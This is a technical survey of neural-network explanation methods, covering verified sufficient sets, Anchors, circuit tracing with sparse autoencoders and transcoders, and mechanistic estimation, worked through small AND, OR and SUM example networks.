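| Network | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| OR | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| SUM | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

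AND needs both inputs, so changing either one to 0 causes a rejection. OR has two separate explanations, and its decision is reversed only when both inputs change. The sufficient sets therefore distinguish AND from OR, whereas Shapley values with a zero baseline gave 0.5 to every feature of all three networks. But the sufficient sets can't distinguish AND from SUM, because those two networks make the same decision on every input.

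The two columns of the table determine each other. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) explains that every sufficient set is a minimal "hitting set" of the contrastive sets, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of them, and that every contrastive set is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient sets. If a set of features S misses some contrastive set entirely, changing the features in that contrastive set can change the decision while S stays fixed, so S does not guarantee the decision. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the decision, some counterexample changes only features outside S, and those features include a contrastive set that S misses.

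Their example is a classifier that accepts when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), its sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. The contrastive sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with both, {x2} and {x1, x3}, so finding them doesn't require running the classifier again. A feature that appears in no sufficient set therefore appears in no contrastive set.

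### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to find a sufficient set is to start with every feature and delete the unnecessary ones:

1. Fix all the features at their actual values.
2. Free one feature, along with any features freed earlier.
3. Use a verifier to find out whether any values of the free features change the decision.
4. If none do, leave the feature free. If some do, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
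5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this procedure to neural networks. It translates each ReLU unit into linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is on, so that a standard optimisation solver can search for a counterexample.

Suppose the algorithm explains OR's decision on (1, 1) and frees x1 first. With x2 fixed at 1, the score is 1 for any value of x1, so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well would allow the input (0, 0), which is rejected, so x2 goes back into the explanation and the result is {x2}. Freeing x2 first gives {x1}. The algorithm has to test the features one after another because each of OR's inputs can be freed alone, but freeing both would leave an empty explanation and a false guarantee.

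The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. If freeing a feature allows the decision to change, it still will after more features are freed, because the earlier counterexample remains valid. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues built on this algorithm, saves these counterexamples and returns one for each feature in the explanation, so the user also learns how the decision could have changed.

The order of deletion can greatly affect the explanation of an image's classification. When Ignatiev and colleagues deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation for a handwritten digit consisted mostly of the bottom of the picture. The explanation was logically correct, but it reflected the order more than the digit. VeriX instead starts with the pixels that affect the score least when changed one at a time. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, this reduced the average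 explanation to 181 pixels, from 294 with a random order.

Even a good order doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation. For a ReLU network, a single check is already NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the deletion algorithm needs one check per feature. Most computer scientists believe that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because it combines a search over sets with a check of every input for each set. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to find smallest sets on twelve tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and ran out of time on three. Where they succeeded, the gain was modest. For a network that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, minimal sets averaged 4.6 votes and smallest sets averaged 3.5.

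### Why guarantees for images cover small changes

If every free pixel may take any value, the guarantee has to hold even for pictures that are mostly noise. As a result, few pixels can be free. In Ignatiev and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the average explanation contained 64% of the pixels, even though the network only had to tell two digits apart.

Later methods therefore usually let each free pixel change by at most a small amount, ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This changes the question, as the small networks show if their inputs can take fractional values. On (1, 1) with ε = 0.2, a free input can fall to 0.8:

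- AND scores 0.8 if one input falls and 0.6 if both do, so it has two sufficient sets, {x1} and {x2}.
- SUM scores 0.8 even if both fall, so its sufficient set is empty.
- OR always scores 1, so its sufficient set is empty too.

Unlike the full guarantee, the limited guarantee separates AND from SUM, because after a small change SUM's score is further from its threshold than AND's is. But the limited guarantee no longer shows that SUM would reject the input if x1 were 0.

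The explanation depends on the choice of ε, just as an attribution depends on the choice of baseline. For one MNIST image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel was free when ε was 1%, so the explanation was empty, while larger values left more pixels fixed. They suggest coloring each pixel by the largest change it can tolerate, so the user can see the effect of ε before choosing a value.

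### How far the guarantees scale

Most progress since 2022 has come from making fewer or easier checks. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which changes VeriX in two ways. It calculates how far the score could fall if each pixel alone varied within ε, and frees the pixels with the smallest possible fall first, which makes explanations smaller. It also tries to free half of the remaining pixels in a single check, and splits that half only if the check fails. Batching gives the same explanation as checking pixels one by one, usually in far fewer checks.

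Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make each check easier by running it on a smaller network:

1. Remove most of the units, and add to the next layer the full range of values that the removed units could have contributed. The smaller network then produces a range for each class's score, and this range always contains the original network's score.
2. Free a pixel and check the smaller network. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class, the guarantee also holds for the original network.
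3. If the check fails, run the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes there too, keep the pixel in the explanation.
4. If it doesn't, the failure came from the simplification. Restore some of the units and check again.

The first version keeps 10% of the units, and each refinement restores another 10%. Given enough time, the algorithm finds the same explanation as deletion on the full network. It took 122 seconds instead of 208 on MNIST, about 20 minutes instead of 31 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and 2.8 hours instead of 6.5 on GTSRB (German traffic signs).

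| Method | Network | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | Two MNIST digits, one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units | None (any value) | 501 of 784 | 53 s |
| VeriX | MNIST, two hidden layers of 10 units | 5% | 187 of 784 | 92 s |
| VeriX+ | The same | 5% | 180 of 784 | 28 s |
| VeriX | GTSRB, small convolutional network | 1% | 569 of 1,024 | 1,898 s |
| VeriX+ | The same | 1% | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
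| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST, seven hidden layers of 200 units | 1% | 204 of 784 | Stopped at 100 s |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, about four million weights | 0.1% | 308 of 1,024 | Stopped at 1,000 s |

These averages come from different computers and different values of ε, so only the rows for VeriX and VeriX+ on the same network are comparable. The last row has the largest network but by far the weakest guarantee. Bassan and colleagues chose an ε of 0.1% there because small changes easily altered that network's decisions.

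FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' method, mostly does without a deletion order. Like Verified SHAP, it bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions of the input. It uses these bounds to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over every other class. It then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping their total possible reduction smaller than that lead, recalculates the bounds for the smaller problem that remains, and repeats. Limiting the total reduction prevents the mistake of freeing both of OR's inputs.

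Loose bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. With ε at 2/255, FAME freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average. The other 548 guarantee the decision, but nobody knows how many of them are necessary. On four smaller networks, the researchers used VeriX+ to finish FAME's explanations. The resulting explanations were smaller than those from VeriX+ alone on three networks and larger on the fourth (333 pixels against 313).

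Another option is to design the network so that it is easier to verify. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which reads one input feature. The worst effect of freeing several features is then the sum of their separate worst effects. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to make the number of checks grow only logarithmically with the number of features. These models can't represent AND's score, though, because the effect of one input depends on the other. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with small networks that read groups of features, but finding the smallest sufficient set is then provably hard again. It also reports that verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks, so nobody can yet compute this kind of explanation for them.

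### Large explanations, and many of them

A list of 180 pixels is hard to read, even with a proof. It is long partly because the network's decision can depend on the background as well as the digit. To classify an image as a 2, a network needs white pixels where the 2 is, but it may also need black pixels at the left, since white ones there could make the digit a 0. Wu and colleagues found many such background pixels in VeriX's explanations, and leaving them out would shorten the explanations but make them false.

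An explanation's size can help identify mistaken classifications and unfamiliar inputs. In the VeriX+ experiments, a small MNIST network needed an average of 177 pixels to guarantee a correct classification and 399 to guarantee a mistaken one. Training the network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs reduced the average for correct classifications to 128. Wu and colleagues also gave a digit classifier photographs from CIFAR-10 and used explanation size to separate them from digits. The photograph had the larger explanation in about 93% of photograph–digit pairs.

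A more serious problem is that one decision can have many explanations. Consider a classifier that accepts when at least 10 of 20 yes-or-no features are 1, and an input where all 20 are 1. Any ten features guarantee acceptance and no nine do, so there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. The deletion algorithm returns one of them, and which one it returns depends on the deletion order the analyst chose. A reader may conclude that the other ten features matter less, although the classifier treats all 20 alike.

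The same applies to the patient with the skin lesions. An explanation that omits skin tone proves that skin tone can't change the diagnosis while the listed features stay fixed, but skin tone may still belong to another sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users list several explanations or state which features they would prefer to see. Either would help, but a complete list can be too long to compute or read.

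### Replacing certainty with a high probability

A strict guarantee can also fail because of an input that would never occur. For example, if a bank's classifier would reject a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, age may have to be part of the explanation for approving an ordinary application. Limiting changes to ε doesn't solve the problem, because it excludes many realistic inputs along with the absurd ones.

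A probabilistic sufficient set requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least τ, such as 95%, when the free features are drawn from a chosen distribution. For AND on (1, 1), fixing x1 and letting x2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability preserves the decision half the time, so x1 alone is not sufficient at τ = 95%. If x2 always equals x1 in the data, and the chosen distribution reflects this, fixing x1 alone preserves the decision every time. The strict version would still include x2, because the input (1, 0) changes the decision even though it never occurs in the data.

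This relaxation breaks the argument that one pass of deletion is enough. Suppose a classifier accepts everything except (1, 0), and we want to explain why it accepts (1, 1), with τ = 70% and all four inputs equally likely. If the algorithm tries freeing x2 first, the decision holds for only 50% of inputs with x1 = 1, so x2 stays fixed. It can then free x1, because the classifier accepts every input with x2 = 1, and it returns {x2}. But the classifier accepts 75% of all inputs, so the empty set would have passed. The single pass misses it because fixing a feature can make the decision less likely, whereas fixing more features never breaks a strict guarantee. In 2021, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved that finding the smallest probabilistic sufficient set is, in the worst case, at least as hard as finding the smallest strict one.

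The rate-distortion formulation, which Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the same idea to the score. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the amount of information kept and the distortion is the resulting error. Here the rate is the number of fixed features, and the distortion, apart from a constant factor, is

D(S) = the average of (score of x − score of x′)²

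where x′ agrees with x on S and has random values elsewhere. The aim is to find the smallest S that keeps D(S) within a chosen limit. For the input (1, 1) and uniformly random replacements, the distortions are:

| Fixed features | AND | OR | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| x1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.2, AND needs both features, while OR and SUM need one. The formulation distinguishes AND from SUM because it uses scores, and fixing one input keeps SUM's score closer to 1 than AND's. To avoid trying every set, Macdonald and colleagues let each feature be partly fixed, estimated the mean and variance of the score layer by layer, and adjusted how much each feature was fixed step by step. This makes the search practical, but the estimates are approximate, so the result is no longer proven.

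### Anchors: sufficiency estimated by sampling

Analysts who can't see the weights can estimate the probability that a decision stays the same by running the classifier on altered inputs. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had also developed LIME, call a rule an anchor if the classifier gives the original answer on at least 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy it. This percentage is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which it applies. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", which the method tests by replacing the other words at random with similar ones.

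The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time instead of deleting features, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It uses most of its runs on candidates that are hard to rank and few on obviously poor ones. It accepts a rule only when the lower end of a confidence interval for its precision exceeds 95%, then chooses the accepted rule with the highest coverage. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

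Anchors require much less computation than proofs, but most aren't strictly sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked anchors for 100 images from each of three datasets and found that 25% guaranteed the decision on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10, even though free pixels could change only by ε. In the VeriX experiments, Wu and colleagues kept each anchor's pixels and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images. After 10 replacements, 85% of MNIST anchors had preserved the decision every time, but after 1,000, only 37% had. This test is harsh because the anchor method allows exceptions. A rule with exactly 95% precision would preserve the decision through 10 independent replacements 60% of the time and through 100 less than 1% of the time, so many of these anchors did better than the method requires.

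Some anchors are also long. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier placed a person in the higher of two income groups with a probability of only 57%. The anchor had to include nine of the person's twelve attributes, because almost any change would have reversed the decision.

To test whether anchors help people, they ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw one or two explanations, from either Anchors or LIME, then predicted the classifier's output on new inputs. Students could answer "I don't know", so coverage here is the share of inputs on which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right.

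| Task | Explanations seen | Precision: Anchors / LIME | Coverage: Anchors / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 100% / 68% | 43% / 89% |
| Income | 2 | 87% / 90% | 62% / 79% |
| Re-arrest | 1 | 98% / 98% | 25% / 55% |
| Re-arrest | 2 | 96% / 73% | 45% / 63% |
| Questions about image 1 | 1 | 93% / 58% | 32% / 72% |
| Questions about image 2 | 1 | 99% / 76% | 27% / 54% |

Precision was higher with anchors in four of the six comparisons and slightly lower in the other two. The students also answered faster with anchors every time, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. But coverage was lower in all six. Multiplying precision by coverage suggests that students with LIME made more correct predictions in every comparison, as well as more wrong ones. Anchors mainly helped them recognize when they didn't know what the classifier would do, which is valuable if a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

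## Circuit explanation: which parts of the network produce the decision

A sufficient set shows that certain inputs guarantee a decision, but not how the network computes the decision from them. AND and SUM have the same sufficient set on (1, 1), although they compute their scores differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, think an explanation should describe the computation.

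A network's weights already describe its computation exactly, so the difficulty is explaining that computation in terms a person can follow. Chris Olah, in his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares a network to a program whose variables have lost their names. Someone who works out that one variable means "wheel" and another means "window" can start to understand the line that combines them into "car".

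### Reading AND, OR and SUM from their weights

The three small networks have two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). When the inputs are 0 or 1, h1 counts how many of them are 1, and h2 is 1 only if both are. With the names "count" and "both", the scores become:

- AND: both
- OR: count − both
- SUM: half of count

AND's circuit consists of h2 and its connections, because h1 has a weight of 0 in the score. OR counts the inputs that are present and subtracts one if both are, so the second input adds nothing. SUM adds half a point to the score for each input present.

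The circuits distinguish all three networks, which neither Shapley values with a zero baseline nor sufficient sets could do.

The names are approximate. If the inputs can be fractions, h1 is a sum rather than a count. OR's score is then the sum of the inputs, capped at 1, so OR accepts (0.5, 0.5). A reader can work this out from the weights, but not from the name "OR" or the network's outputs on the four original inputs.

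### From internal features to a tested circuit

In a larger network, the work has four steps:

1. Find the internal features. In the simplest case, each unit represents one.
2. Name them. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most, and may also generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, or draw test images.
3. Trace the weights between the features, keeping the connections that matter most to the score.
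4. Test the account by changing the features and checking whether the score changes as predicted.

The usual tests are ablation and patching. Ablation sets an internal feature to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces the feature's value with its value on another input. Suppose an analyst runs the three networks on (1, 1) but replaces h2 with its value on (0, 1), which is 0. AND's score falls from 1 to 0, SUM's stays at 1, and OR's rises to 2. OR's decision stays the same, so someone looking only at decisions would wrongly conclude that OR doesn't use h2.

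Patching can also mislead. If the analyst replaces only h1 with its value on (0, 1), OR's score falls to 1 − 1 = 0 and OR rejects, although it accepts both (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rejection comes from an internal state, h1 = h2 = 1, that no input produces. Sampling methods have a similar problem when they combine an input with a baseline.

Two measures summarise such tests. Faithfulness is the share of the network's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active:

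faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)]

Here m is a measure such as the average score, and "nothing" means that the analyst has ablated every part. Completeness uses the same formula for the network with the circuit removed, so lower is better, despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as h2 does for AND on (1, 1) when ablation sets units to zero. For OR, h1 alone has a faithfulness of 2, because the part that corrects the double count is missing. Stricter tests include causal scrubbing, which randomises everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

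### A car detector in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, applied this approach to InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found a unit in a later layer that responds to cars, and traced its response to units in earlier layers that detect windows, car bodies and wheels.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The connection between two kinds of unit is therefore also a grid of weights. The earlier feature activates the later unit when it appears where the weight is positive, and suppresses it where the weight is negative. The car unit responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom, so its weights describe the layout of a car as well as its parts. If this account is right, turning the window and wheel grids upside down should produce a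 detector for upside-down cars.

The circuit explanation depends on correctly naming what the earlier units detect. Olah and colleagues gave their most detailed evidence for such names with curve detectors, simpler units that each respond to curves at one angle. When they rotated an image of a curve, one detector's response faded and the next detector became active. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. But they didn't understand what many of the smaller weights did.

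In the next layer of the car circuit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit is just for cars.

### Why one unit can respond to several things

Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units, called polysemantic, make weights much harder to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

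The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more internal features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe shows how this can work. In its smallest version, the network stores two features in one number:

h = car − dog

A later layer recovers the "car" and "dog" features from a single unit h as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). An image of a car gives h = 1, so the later layer recovers 1 for "car" and 0 for "dog". An image of a dog gives h = −1 and the opposite result. If an image contains both, h is 0 and the network misses both. This arrangement saves a unit and works well as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

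A layer of n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for many more features. Features in these directions interfere with each other slightly. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic units, since random noise during training can also lead a network to spread a feature over several units.

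A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to separate the features again. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations x of one layer:

f = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The list f usually has many more entries than x. Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the biases b and c so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of f are active at a time. In the toy model, an SAE could turn h into the two entries ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), one for cars and one for dogs. Researchers treat each entry of f as an internal feature and try to name it.

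An SAE describes what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has the same design, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer's computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares matched SAEs and transcoders in six parts of an image generator. With the same number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate.

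With transcoders, researchers can calculate how much one internal feature directly affects another on a particular input:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For OR on the input (1, 1), h1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the score and h2 contributes 1 × (−1) = −1. This is also an additive attribution, but it assigns contributions to internal parts of the network rather than to input features.

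In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built such graphs for transformers. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and alternates layers of ordinary units with attention layers, which move information between the pieces. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer of units.

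The replacement only approximates the network. In an 18-layer language model, the replacement using the largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases. When Ameisen and colleagues study a single input, they add back the missing amounts as "error nodes" so that the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret these nodes, and the graphs take the attention patterns from the original network without explaining them.

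### How much of a decision recent circuits recover

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for the connections that vision transformers use to recognise each class of object. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the network classified correctly and made a copy of each with the object removed and the gap filled in. One at a time, they replaced each connection's value with its value from the edited copy, and discarded the connection if the score hardly changed. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy.

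This accuracy was measured only on photographs of the class in question, so a circuit could achieve it by also accepting photographs of other classes. Żukowska and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since they combined circuits for two classes and could tell the classes apart without further training. Their method also can't detect whether the network uses the background, because the background is the same in both versions of each photograph. Circuits found for the same class from different samples of photographs overlapped only partly, which raises the question of whether a correct circuit has to be unique.

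*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses SAE features instead of connections between large components. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers mainly represent the colour green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6 and detectors for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

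Across 1,500 photographs, such circuits had an average faithfulness of 94% in an ordinary vision transformer, 85% in DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and 82% in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Circuits made of single units reached only 61%, 43% and 32% in the same three models.

The evidence for the connections inside these circuits is weaker. In the ordinary vision transformer, ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its later features by 55% on average, compared with 36% for randomly chosen features. Removing the whole circuit eliminated almost all of the class score, but removing a random one eliminated 78%, so this second result is weaker evidence than it seems.

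Text networks provide the most detailed circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers studied how the networks chose between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.

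The circuit for this choice has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early internal feature is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first feature to locate the opening mark and copies the second feature's value from that position, which determines the answer. Across 20 such tasks, circuits in the sparse network were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

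Ordinary networks can have fairly small circuits too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 ordinary units accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two verbs' scores, without any SAE. Arora and colleagues also found that circuits built from activations inside a layer, just after its non-linear step, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layer's final outputs. This effect of where activations are measured may explain the apparent conflict with the poor results for single units in vision transformers.

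Two narrower results are consistent with this. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an 11-unit circuit that keeps 95% of the probability a language model gives to the word "eat". Removing the circuit leaves 20% of that probability, so other parts of the network can partly produce the same prediction. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) finds circuits in the language model Gemma-2 2B for five simple text tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

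| Source | Network and task | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B, one class of object | Under 10% of connections | Nearly all of the accuracy on that class |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Three vision transformers, classes of object | SAE features, averaged over several circuit sizes | 82–94% of the class score |
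| Gao and colleagues | Sparse transformer, choice of quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 connections | Nearly all of the task performance |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, singular or plural verb | About 200 units | Nearly all of the difference in scores |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Sparse language model, the word "eat" | 11 units | 95% of the probability |
| *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* | Gemma-2 2B, five text tasks | Connections between word positions | 90–97% of the accuracy |

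The last column mixes accuracies, scores and probabilities, so it can't be used to rank the methods. A circuit can recover most of the network's score and still make a different decision. If the network scores an input at 0.80 and the threshold is 0.75, a circuit that recovers 90% of that score gives 0.72 and rejects the input, which the network accepts.

### What a circuit predicts beyond one input

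An attribution or a sufficient set applies to only one input, while a circuit can cover many inputs and also lets an analyst predict the effect of editing the network. For example, if the bias of h2 is changed from −1 to 0, h2 becomes equal to h1. AND then accepts every input with at least one 1, OR rejects every input, and SUM doesn't change. An analyst can work this out from the circuits without running the edited networks, but couldn't do so from the Shapley values or sufficient sets of the originals.

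Gao and colleagues used one of their circuits to predict how a network would behave on inputs they hadn't yet tried. The circuit determines whether a list in computer code is inside another list, and so whether it needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the network to make mistakes on long lists. The complete network did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

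In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a circuit by swapping internal features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, although they also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

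Editing circuits can also reduce a classifier's errors. Writing a misleading word on a photograph can make OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classify it by that word. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that carry the effect of the writing and suppressed them. When the writing was large, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 39% to 3%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57% to 56%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. Researchers have used similar edits to make classifiers rely less on misleading backgrounds.

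Some circuits describe a network's general behaviour rather than its response to particular inputs. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers and used the transcoders' weights to connect internal features across layers. They also traced circuits for single images. The circuit for a photograph of a school bus runs from colours and textures to wheels and windows, then to working vehicles and school buses.

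To test the general circuits, Chen, Li and Peng ablated the ten features with the strongest connections for each of 50 classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas ablating random features raised it slightly, to 66%. They had measured each connection's strength by multiplying its weight by how often the two features were active together in the data, because large weights often connect features that rarely activate together. When they chose features by the weights alone, accuracy fell only to 48%.

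### Partial coverage and heavy labour

The main practical objection is that circuit explanations take a lot of work and leave much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues typically simplified a graph to a tenth of its nodes, which lost 20% of the behaviour it explained. The simplified graph could still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

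The connections whose removal breaks a behaviour can be only a small part of the circuit that produces it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four language models represent whether something is alive. Ablating only 20 connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in each model, but the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large and spread throughout the network.

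Lindsey and colleagues reply that their method, like a microscope, is valuable if it leads to discoveries, even if it doesn't show everything. Olah and colleagues similarly argue that a claim about a small circuit covers less than a claim about the whole network, but researchers can test it rigorously.

Both replies are convincing when the aim is to find a mechanism. If a circuit contains a path from skin tone to a diagnosis, and patching confirms it, there is no need to explain the rest of the network. The replies are much weaker when the aim is to rule a mechanism out. If a circuit recovers 90% of the score and contains no such path, skin tone may still act through the other 10%.

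The labour needed to explain circuits is shrinking faster than the gaps in coverage. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the graphs that Anthropic's researchers use, the step of grouping related features can alone take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this step to GPT-5 mini, a small language model, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

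Researchers compared the automated method's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of each group, another language model picked out the texts that activated it with about 82% accuracy, both for human groups and for machine groups of similar size. The automated method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation.

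Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated circuit explanation, from tracing a circuit to describing its parts. They scored each description of a group of units by how well a language model could use it to predict what activates the group and how the group affects the output. On questions about state capitals, machine descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting activation, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78, and better at predicting effects on the output, with 0.81 against 0.65. These scores show that the descriptions are informative, but a well-described circuit can still omit something important.

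Automation has helped less with images. Researchers labelled about 6,600 internal features by hand for the Granny Smith circuit, and they consider automatic labelling considerably harder for images than for text. Anthropic has released open software that generates graphs for several publicly available language models, so people don't have to build everything themselves.

Another option is to train networks that are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary networks. But sparse networks are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate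 between the two networks' activations, so that the sparse network could help explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and they haven't yet found a way to scale sparse networks beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret.

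## Mechanistic estimation: explanations used by an algorithm

Researchers who trace circuits have to keep them small enough to read, which is partly why so much of a network stays unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require explanations to be readable. Its researchers think the full explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation together with the weights to estimate facts about the network's behavior, such as the share of loan applications it accepts.

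Mechanistic estimation is more ambitious than tracing circuits, because the explanation has to cover all the structure in the network. But people don't have to be able to understand the explanation. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. ARC also considers it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the parts of a network that matter most for safety.

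### Deduction and induction

Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. An analyst runs it on 100 random inputs and it returns 1 every time. Sampling then gives an estimate of 1, because it treats the 100 inputs as representative of the rest. A mechanistic estimator with the same information should, ARC argues, return

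(100 × 1 + (2^n − 100) × 0) / 2^n = 100/2^n

With 20 inputs, this is about 0.0001. The estimator counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the earlier figure of 0 for all other inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects the two groups.

This is a terrible answer for someone who only wants the average, since a hundred 1s in a row are overwhelming evidence that the network usually returns 1. But ARC argues that if the network always returns 1, something in its structure makes it do so. A short explanation should be able to describe this structure, and the estimator should return 1 only when it has that explanation. A bad mechanistic estimate therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete, whereas sampling gives the right number even without an explanation.

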